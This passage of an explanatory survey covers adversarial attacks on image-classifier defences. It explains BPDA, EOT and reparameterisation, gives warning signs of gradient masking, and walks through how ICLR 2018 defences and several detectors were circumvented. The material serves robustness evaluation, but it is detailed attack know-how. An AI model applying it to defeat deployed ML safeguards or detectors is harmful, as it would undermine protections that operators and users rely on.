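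The true gradient is zero, because inputs of 0.53 and 0.55 give the same score if exact ties round down. Replacing rounding with the identity function makes the score 0.55 − x, which has a gradient of −1. The attacker wants a lower score, so they increase the input in steps of 0.01.

| Steps taken | Input | Rounded input | Real score | True gradient | Gradient with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
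| 0 | 0.54 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | +0.05 | None, as the score jumps here | −1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0 | −1 |

The first step produces no visible change, so an attacker who watched only the score might give up. The second step crosses the rounding boundary and flips the label. Rounding had not removed the adversarial example at 0.56, which is only 0.02 from the original.

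#### Why the stand-in belongs only on the backward pass

Deleting the preprocessor and attacking the bare classifier can fail. If the score is instead 0.52 minus the rounded value and the input starts at 0.50, an attacker who replaces the rounding with the identity in both directions computes 0.52 − x, gets −0.01 at an input of 0.53, and stops. The real system rounds 0.53 to 0.5, computes +0.02 and keeps the correct label. An attacker who runs the real rounding forwards gets that +0.02 and continues to 0.56, where the real score is −0.08.

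The forward pass also determines the values at which the later layers compute their gradients. This makes no difference in these examples, because the gradient after rounding is −1 everywhere. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so if the later layers receive 0.54 when the real preprocessor would give them 0.5, they compute the gradient for an input they would never receive in use. Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes against two defences. It was useless against one and many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

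#### The general case

The identity function is a poor approximation of a layer whose output doesn't resemble its input. For such a layer fⁱ, the attacker finds a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), then uses fⁱ in the forward pass and the derivative of g in the backward pass.

Suppose a layer outputs 1 if its input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The attacker can replace this step with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−s(x − 0.5))), where s sets the steepness. With s = 20, the derivative is 3.9 at an input of 0.45 and 0.05 at 0.2, both large enough to use. With s = 200, the curve follows the step much more closely, but the derivative falls to 0.009 at 0.45 and about 10⁻²⁴ at 0.2. The attacker therefore has to accept some inaccuracy to keep the gradients usable.

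Machine learning researchers already used the simplest form of this trick to train networks with hard thresholds. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville credit it to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it the straight-through estimator. They note that it is biased and that its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer of neurons. The estimator is still used outside security. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) keeps a simulation's forward pass exact, uses a smooth approximation on the backward pass, and reports that the resulting gradients are effective despite their possible bias.

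BPDA's gradient is biased, so each step is slightly wrong and the attack often needs more steps than an ordinary one. Attackers can tolerate this because the errors matter less over many steps, as long as the stand-in resembles the real layer. They can also check the result by running the finished image through the complete defended system. BPDA is also useful for differentiable layers whose true gradient is unhelpful.

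### EOT for random defences

Some defences resize or shift each image at random, or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient then depends on the random draw, and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail on the next. Let t be a random transformation from a distribution T. The attacker optimises the average output over all the transformations, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

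∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

At each step of the attack, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes a gradient through each and shifts the image in the direction of the average gradient. If the randomness is inside the network, the attacker instead runs the same image through it k times.

Averaging the gradient over more random draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose that one pixel's gradient follows a normal distribution across draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, so an attack that uses one draw per step is not much better than guessing for that pixel. With 25 draws, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.2 and the sign is wrong 16% of the time. With 100 draws, it is wrong 2.3% of the time. Using k draws per step means computing k times as many gradients. PGD also averages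 over successive steps to some extent, so k can often be small, and Athalye and colleagues found 10 draws enough for one defence.

The attacker has to make new random draws at every step. If the attacker reuses the same ten shifts throughout, the search may find a perturbation that works only for those ten. One team of defenders tested its own defence with a small fixed set of random patterns and concluded that it worked. Athalye and colleagues broke it by sampling from the whole distribution.

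Athalye had developed EOT with other colleagues in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier adversarial examples tended to fail when photographed from a new angle, so EOT optimised over random changes of viewpoint. A defence that randomly transforms its input poses much the same problem for an attacker. If the transformation also has no useful derivative, the attacker can use BPDA to compute each gradient and EOT to average them.

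### Reparameterisation for long loops

Other defences clean each input with an optimisation loop, which moves it step by step towards something that looks like ordinary data. Backpropagation has to go through every step, multiplying the derivatives together. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.8 per step shrinks the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger.

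The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among inputs that it would leave alone. Let g be the cleaning loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The defended classifier then computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), which no longer involves the loop, so the attacker follows the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z.

For example, suppose an input is a point on a flat surface, and the loop takes 100 steps to move it onto a circle of radius 1. The loop doesn't move points that are already on the circle, and each of those points can be written as (cos z, sin z), where z is an angle. The attacker therefore sets h(z) = (cos z, sin z) and searches over z, which requires one simple derivative instead of a product of 100.

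For images, h can be a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker must still stay close to the original image x, so Athalye and colleagues minimise

‖h(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(h(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and c balances the two terms. This resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack, except that the search covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

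Reparameterisation fails if there is no adversarial example among the inputs that the loop is supposed to leave unchanged, or if the loop does change those inputs. In one defence, the loop was supposed to return a generator's pictures unchanged but altered them slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then treated the whole loop as a layer without a useful gradient and attacked it with BPDA, with partial success.

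### Five warning signs

An evaluator may not realise that a defence obfuscates its gradient, particularly if its designer didn't intend this. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, each of which is something that a properly working attack would not produce:

1. **Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative white-box attack should be the stronger of the two. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss.
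2. **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** Extra knowledge can't weaken the best attack, so the gradient that the white-box attack relies on must be misleading it.
3. **Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.** An attacker without a budget should always succeed. Even ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier that sees identical inputs from ten equally common classes can get at most 10% right.
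4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Random noise is a very inefficient way to attack, as the linear example showed. If 100,000 or more random points within the budget include an adversarial example and the gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack isn't working.
5. **A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.** Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the best attack can't get worse as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should make it much more successful.

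All five signs show that an attack is performing badly, but masking is only one possible reason. For instance, the fast gradient sign method showed the fifth sign on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, probably because the method takes only one step. The evaluator should first improve the attack and see whether the sign goes away.

The first sign also misses masking that affects only single-step attacks. A network whose loss curves sharply around each image will resist the fast gradient sign method but not PGD, so the stronger attack succeeds more often, as it would against a sound model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack as another sign of masking, and reports such signs in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. How large a drop should cause suspicion is a matter of judgement. The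 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about ten percentage points when the attack changed from a single step to 20 steps of PGD, but Athalye and colleagues believe that the method used to train it doesn't obfuscate gradients.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began using them as a test to show that a defence did not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and offers a counterexample.

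Their example is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs. The network learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer image classifier, on all 1,000 classes. They attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts, then used EOT to repeat the attack on the noisy networks, averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. The table gives the accuracy of networks with the version of PNI in which all the weights in a layer share the same noise strength.

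| Network | Budget ε | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, PNI seemed to improve accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. With EOT, the noisy networks did worse than networks without noise. This reversal occurred in all 16 tested combinations of network, budget and version of PNI. The comparison is fair even though EOT takes more computation, because a network without noise gives the same gradient every time, so averaging wouldn't change it. The attack still needs several steps to expose the weakness. When EOT was combined with a single-step attack, PNI appeared to help in 7 of the 16 combinations.

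Besides hiding existing weaknesses, the noise may have weakened the attacks used in adversarial training. At ε = 4/255, the ResNet-50 with PNI classified 82.02% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.12% for the one without. Weaker training attacks could explain this difference, because they often make a network more accurate on unaltered images but less robust.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues rely on the original PNI paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist, and they don't report running all five checks on their own networks. Their figures do rule out the first sign, since PGD always reduced accuracy more than the single-step attack did. A noise-based defence could plausibly pass the other four checks too. The noise weakens PGD without stopping it, so PGD can still beat black-box attacks and random sampling, improve with a larger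 perturbation budget and reach 100% success when the budget is unlimited. The checklist is good at detecting attacks that have broken down, but it may miss those that are only weakened.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with EOT to the checklist, but they caution that even this may not reveal every case. Networks without randomness can also mask their gradients, and EOT makes no difference to them. Label smoothing, a common training technique, moves a little of each label's probability from the true class to the others. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that this can mask gradients and make adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. The paper describes this as a new category of masking, separate from shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients. Its attack takes its initial directions from a surrogate with unmasked gradients, then uses them to guide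 the search on the target.

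## The ICLR 2018 defences, case by case

Athalye and colleagues, who coined the term "obfuscated gradients", also tested the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. They chose papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

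*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that its attacks completely circumvented six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and partially circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. "Completely" slightly overstates the result, since two of the six still had accuracies of 5% and 9% under attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defence under its own paper's threat model, so a successful attack would refute that paper's claim. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images, each with a randomly chosen target label. They used PGD for the ℓ∞ norm and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for the ℓ2 norm, with between 100 and 10,000 steps.

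Only four of the nine teams had published their complete code by then, and Athalye and colleagues wrote their own version of each defence. In slides for a talk on the study, Carlini (2018) said they had first reproduced the original claims against the original, weaker attacks, then shown the defenders their results. In the paper, they thank members of five of the seven teams for discussing their defences. Carlini also said in the slides that the study might still contain mistakes, and two years later he and one of the defenders published a correction to it.

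### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) built on co-author Goodfellow's argument that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. They tried to break the linearity by recoding each pixel value as a list of l digits, where digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like mercury rising past the marks on a thermometer.

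Like rounding, this gives each pixel a gradient of zero. The designers therefore invented Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), an attack that searches over the digits, and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. The resulting network was 79.16% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they knew, compared with a previous best of 50%.

In their own results, a black-box attack did better than the white-box one, which was a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%.

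Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. In place of each digit's sudden jump from 0 to 1, they used a ramp:

min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

The ramp is flat until the pixel value passes the mark, then rises with a slope of 1, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. (The paper describes the original digit as the ramp rounded down. It must mean rounded up, because rounding down would turn almost every digit into 0.)

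Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than an ordinary network's. With adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't use the encoding, keeps 47% at the same budget. The encoding therefore made adversarial training less effective, because the network was trained only against LS-PGA and did not become resistant to stronger attacks.

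### Five transformations of the input

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the perturbation before the classifier saw the image. They tested five methods:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges them and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves eight possible levels for each colour value.
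- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimisation drops pixels at random, each with a probability of one half, and builds the smoothest image that fits the remaining ones.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The patches come from a store of a million taken from clean images, and in the strongest version the system picks at random among the ten that best match each place.

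Guo and colleagues expected the last two to be the strongest because both are random and hard to differentiate. They rejected median filtering as probably weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

However, none of their attackers knew about the transformation. Their grey-box attacker had the network's weights but attacked the network as if it received images directly. Against the strongest of these attacks with small perturbations, the best defences kept over 60% accuracy. With perturbations six times as large, cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting kept between 30.5% and 49.5%, depending on the attack. The paper argues that even an attacker who knew the transformation would find the system difficult to attack, but leaves attacks designed to do so to future work.

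Athalye and colleagues carried out such attacks. EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, was enough to defeat cropping. BPDA defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity function as the stand-in, and the two random reconstructions required both techniques. The attack produced the chosen wrong label every time and reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest defence. This refutes the argument about informed attackers but doesn't contradict the grey-box measurements. Guo's team told Athalye's team that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know all the details of the quilting process.

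#### How large the perturbation was

Athalye and colleagues give two different budgets for this test in the published version of their study. The results table lists an ℓ2 distance of 0.005, while the text gives a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05, ten times larger.

The definition that Guo and colleagues use settles the question. They measure the size of a perturbation relative to the image:

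‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

The study puts this ratio at 0.01. Dividing both norms by the square root of the number of values turns them into root-mean-square sizes without changing the ratio. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so the image's root-mean-square brightness is at most 1 and the perturbation's root-mean-square size is at most 0.01, which rules out the figure of 0.05. The figure of 0.005 would fit an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, which is ordinary. The table is almost certainly right, and the perturbation was little more than one brightness level out of 255.

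### A detector that nobody proposed as a defence

Xingjun Ma and colleagues studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's neighbours are spaced around it. To compute it, they ran the input and a batch of ordinary images through the network and measured the distances between their activations, the numbers that a layer passes on. If r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and rₖ the distance to the k-th nearest, then

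LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

LID is high when the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Ma's team found that adversarial examples from existing attacks had much higher LID than normal images. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the LID at each layer.

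The team told Athalye and colleagues that it did not intend this as a defence. But it had argued that the detector was hard to evade, because an attack with an extra term for lowering the LID never succeeded. That attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its complete failure was a warning sign. The attack failed because of the misleading nearest-neighbour gradient described earlier.

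Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and attacked the classifier alone, rather than trying to repair this gradient. They continued each search for an adversarial example until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. At ε = 0.015, the resulting examples reduced accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

An attacker therefore did not need to know about the detector to evade it. This is worse than failing against an adaptive attack, and it suggests that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks. The study's table gives an accuracy of 5% at ε = 0.031, which is odd because a larger budget should not leave the classifier more accurate. The paper does not explain the difference, but the detector fails at either accuracy.

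### Stochastic activation pruning and its erratum

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated the contest between attacker and defender as a game in which the best strategy is partly random. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) can be added to a finished network without further training. In each layer, it works as follows:

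1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its absolute value.
2. Draw activations at random with these probabilities, putting each one back after it is drawn. The usual number of draws equals the number of activations in the layer.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each of the others by its chance of coming up at least once, so that its average value stays the same.

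Suppose a layer has activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1. With four draws, the 5 has a 94% chance of being kept, and is scaled up to 5.3 if it is. Each 1 has only a 34% chance of being kept, and is scaled up to 2.9 if it is.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP mainly with the fast gradient sign method, averaging gradients over several random draws. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the SAP tests used only single-step attacks, but the March 2018 version of the SAP paper also plots an iterative attack. Dhillon and colleagues describe that attack as noisier and needing much more computation than one on an ordinary network.

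Athalye and colleagues used PGD with EOT, averaging ten gradients per step, and had to fix a numerical problem caused by SAP dividing by numbers close to zero. They reported accuracies of 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10% under a stricter test, in which the attack succeeded only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

These figures came from a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that SAP is meant to average its output over many runs of the network, and that the copy left this step out. The copy needed twice as many draws per layer to match the original accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images, and more draws mean less pruning. In the example above, eight draws instead of four would raise the survival rate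 of each 1 from 34% to 57%.

When Dhillon and Carlini used the correct number of draws and averaged 100 runs, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time at ε = 0.031. They then made adversarial examples on the same network without SAP, and these succeeded against the defended network 70% of the time, so the defended network's own gradient must have been misleading.

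That result suggested a better attack, a form of BPDA that kept the pruning on the forward pass but computed the gradient as if it weren't there. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict on SAP was therefore right, but the evidence for it and the method for handling SAP's gradients were wrong. Dhillon and Carlini warn against using BPDA for every difficult gradient, because careless use often weakens the attack.

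Carlini had written the faulty copy and took sole responsibility for it. According to the erratum, the need for an unusual setting should have revealed the mistake earlier, and the mistake was found only because both teams had published their code.

### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues added a random preprocessing step to an ImageNet classifier. The system enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

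According to Athalye and colleagues, Xie's team tried three attacks. The first ignored the defence, the second assumed one fixed combination, and the third used a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. The team dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

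However, an attacker doesn't need to process all 12,528 combinations at every step. EOT uses a few new ones each time, whereas the designers' strongest test reused a fixed set. With ε = 0.031, EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, and the network gave every image the label the attacker wanted.

The researchers again counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. This is a demanding standard for a randomised defence, because a perturbation that worked on 90% of draws would pass only about 35% of the time.

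### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two further defences replace the input with a similar image that looks more like ordinary data. Both involve long computations, which make the gradient vanish or explode.

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it, to try to find the most probable image within ε of the input. The idea is that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions where ordinary images are rare, so this search should move them back towards normal ones. Song's team claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They considered it impractical to attack the complete system because its gradient vanishes and takes a lot of computation to obtain.

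Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the long computation. BPDA works well on PixelDefend because the cleaned image is never more than ε away from the input. Accuracy fell to 9%. They tested the defence with PixelCNN++, a later version of the network for which a trained model was available, so the system was not identical to the original. They also combined PixelDefend with adversarial training and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

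Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator that turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). To classify an image x, the system searches from several random starting points for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The designers did not show that it works on CIFAR-10, so the study tested it on MNIST digits.

Samangouei's team had attacked the system by backpropagating through the whole search. Even without a limit on the perturbation, the Carlini–Wagner attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest version and under 5% for the strongest. LID had shown the same warning sign, and the long search had probably spoiled the gradient.

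Athalye and colleagues first tested the principle behind Defense-GAN by reparameterisation, searching for adversarial examples only among images the generator could produce. With 50,000 steps per image, they found one every time. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect Defense-GAN would therefore require somewhat larger perturbations but would not stop the attack.

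Those examples failed against the real search, which alters the generator's pictures slightly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%, a success rate of 45%. (The appendix also describes this as 50%.)

It is unclear how much protection the remaining 55% represents. The defence's resistance came from an error in its search rather than the mechanism its designers had proposed, and a better attack might overcome it. A team including Andrew Ilyas had independently developed a nearly identical defence and found the same weakness in the principle. They added adversarial training to make it more robust, but Athalye and colleagues did not test that version.

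### The two papers whose claims survived

The remaining two papers used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on PGD examples. Athalye and colleagues measured its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 47% with ε = 0.031, no lower than the 45.8% that Mądry's team had reported for 20 steps of PGD. Mądry's team had also run all the tests for the five warning signs. In his slides, Carlini suggested this network and Defense-GAN as challenges for other attackers.

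Athalye and colleagues note that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other norms.

Taesik Na and colleagues used cascade adversarial training, which takes less computation. They trained one network, made adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack, and added these to the training data for a second network. While training the second network, they also made examples on it with a single-step attack, and they added a loss term to keep its logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image close together.

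The study could not reduce the accuracy that Na's team had claimed, which was only 16% at ε = 0.015. Mądry's method gives over 70% at the same ε. Na's defence was weak, but the claim held up because the team had run the Carlini–Wagner attack properly and reported the poor result.

### Comparing the results

The "claimed" column gives accuracy under the designers' own attacks unless it states otherwise.

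| Defence | Dataset | Norm and budget | Claimed | In the study | Successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.005 (root mean square) | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | No attack evaded the detector | 5% | High-confidence examples |
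| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | About 83% without an attack | 0%, corrected to 0.1% in 2020 | EOT, then BPDA in 2020 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 (per pixel) | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% | None |
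| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None |

The ℓ2 budgets for Defense-GAN and the input transformations are on different scales, although they look the same. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues give the average distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier as 0.0019 per pixel, or 1.45 in the usual ℓ2 norm. The second number is roughly the first multiplied by 784, the number of pixels in a digit image. The largest successful perturbation against Defense-GAN, 0.0051 per pixel, therefore has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.0, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white. Its root-mean-square size is 0.14, nearly 30 times the budget for the input transformations, so Defense-GAN's 55% is not a result for barely visible changes.

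Accuracies on different datasets aren't directly comparable, because robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and hardest on ImageNet. Four teams had suggested combining their defence with adversarial training, but the study gives results for only two of these combinations, with thermometer encoding and with PixelDefend. The 0% accuracies for input transformations and random resizing are for those defences without adversarial training.

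## Other defences broken by attacks built for them

Masked gradients explained most of the failures of 2018. Surveys from 2017, 2020 and 2022 tested 32 more defences and reached similar conclusions, but found more varied causes of failure. Some defences hid their gradients. Others looked strong because their designers had attacked them with a badly chosen loss function, stopped the attack too early or made a mistake in the code.

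### Ten detectors

A detector only has to notice an adversarial example and reject it, which sounds easier than classifying it correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that the detector exists. The second knows all its parameters. The third knows how the detector was trained but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data, so it trains a similar detector and develops its attack on that.

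Six of the ten did much worse than expected even against the first attacker. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had trained a small network to recognise adversarial examples from the classifier's internal activations. It caught 99% of those made with the fast gradient sign method or the saliency map attack. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version the researchers could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

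Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tried to detect adversarial images with principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial digits used the last patterns far more than real digits did. But this difference was an artefact of MNIST, where the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are black in nearly every image because the digits are centred. Attacks confined to the earlier patterns went undetected, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial and real images showed no such difference.

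An attacker who knows about the detector needs a loss function that covers both jobs. For a detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an eleventh label, "adversarial", whose logit is

G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Here Z(x)ⱼ are the classifier's ten logits, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the input as adversarial. If the highest of the ten logits is 12 and D is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 18 and the combined system labels the input adversarial. If D is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 6 and the system returns the classifier's label. The usual attack, aimed at one of the ten real labels, now has to fool both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 perturbation on digits rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

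The same trick failed against a detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, because it measures disagreement using probabilities instead of logits, and the probabilities vary so widely in size that no constant λ balances the terms of the attack. Testing with this attack alone would have made the defence look fairly robust. The researchers then dropped the disagreement term. They drew several fixed versions of the random network and looked for a perturbation that produced the same wrong label on all of them, since a network that is consistently wrong shows no disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

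Feinman's detector forced attackers to increase the average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, which is still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. A second detector from the same team checked whether an input's activations resembled those of training images with the same label. Evading it on MNIST took an average perturbation of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals. Success on MNIST alone is poor evidence that a defence works.

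### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from the main machine learning conferences. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

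The researchers picked each of the thirteen defences to illustrate a different idea, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, although they did report every defence they had picked. They stress that some of the ideas behind the defences may still have merit. Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks that the defences' designers had tried.

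#### A network built to have no useful gradient

The clearest case of masking is the k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network, which masks its gradients deliberately. An ordinary network sets negative activations to zero, while a k-WTA network keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's activations are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, a tiny change to the input can push the second above the first, and the next layer then receives a different pattern. The loss therefore jumps even when the input changes by less than 0.1% of the brightness range, and the gradient describes the loss only over the short stretch between two jumps.

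k-WTA's designers tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box option. Tramèr and colleagues reply that transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack.

At each step, their own attack estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random points around the current image, with noise as large as the budget of 8/255. (The proposal in the discussion is to estimate the slope from differences in the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients.) After 100 steps, accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% the designers had claimed. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

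#### A loss that rewarded the wrong thing

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, proposes a detector whose failure had little to do with masking. The detector adds random noise to an input and measures how much the top label's lead over the other labels shrinks. For an ordinary photograph, the top label should keep most of its lead. The invented numbers below show why the detector catches standard attacks.

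| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Adversarial example with the smallest perturbation | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector rejects both adversarial examples. PGD makes the classifier far too confident, and a minimal perturbation leaves the image so close to the boundary that noise pushes it back across. Roth's team also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label survive the noise better, but this helped the attack only slightly because PGD still drove the confidence too high.

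Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary photograph xₜ from another class and copied its logits by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

The altered image then has a lead like that of an ordinary photograph. All of these images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When the researchers applied EOT to this new loss, the detector caught none. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught only 10% even without EOT, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting ordinary images.

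Both the failed attack and the successful one used EOT, so the difference was in the loss. The result may not extend to adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are much harder to match, and Tramèr and colleagues leave that question open.

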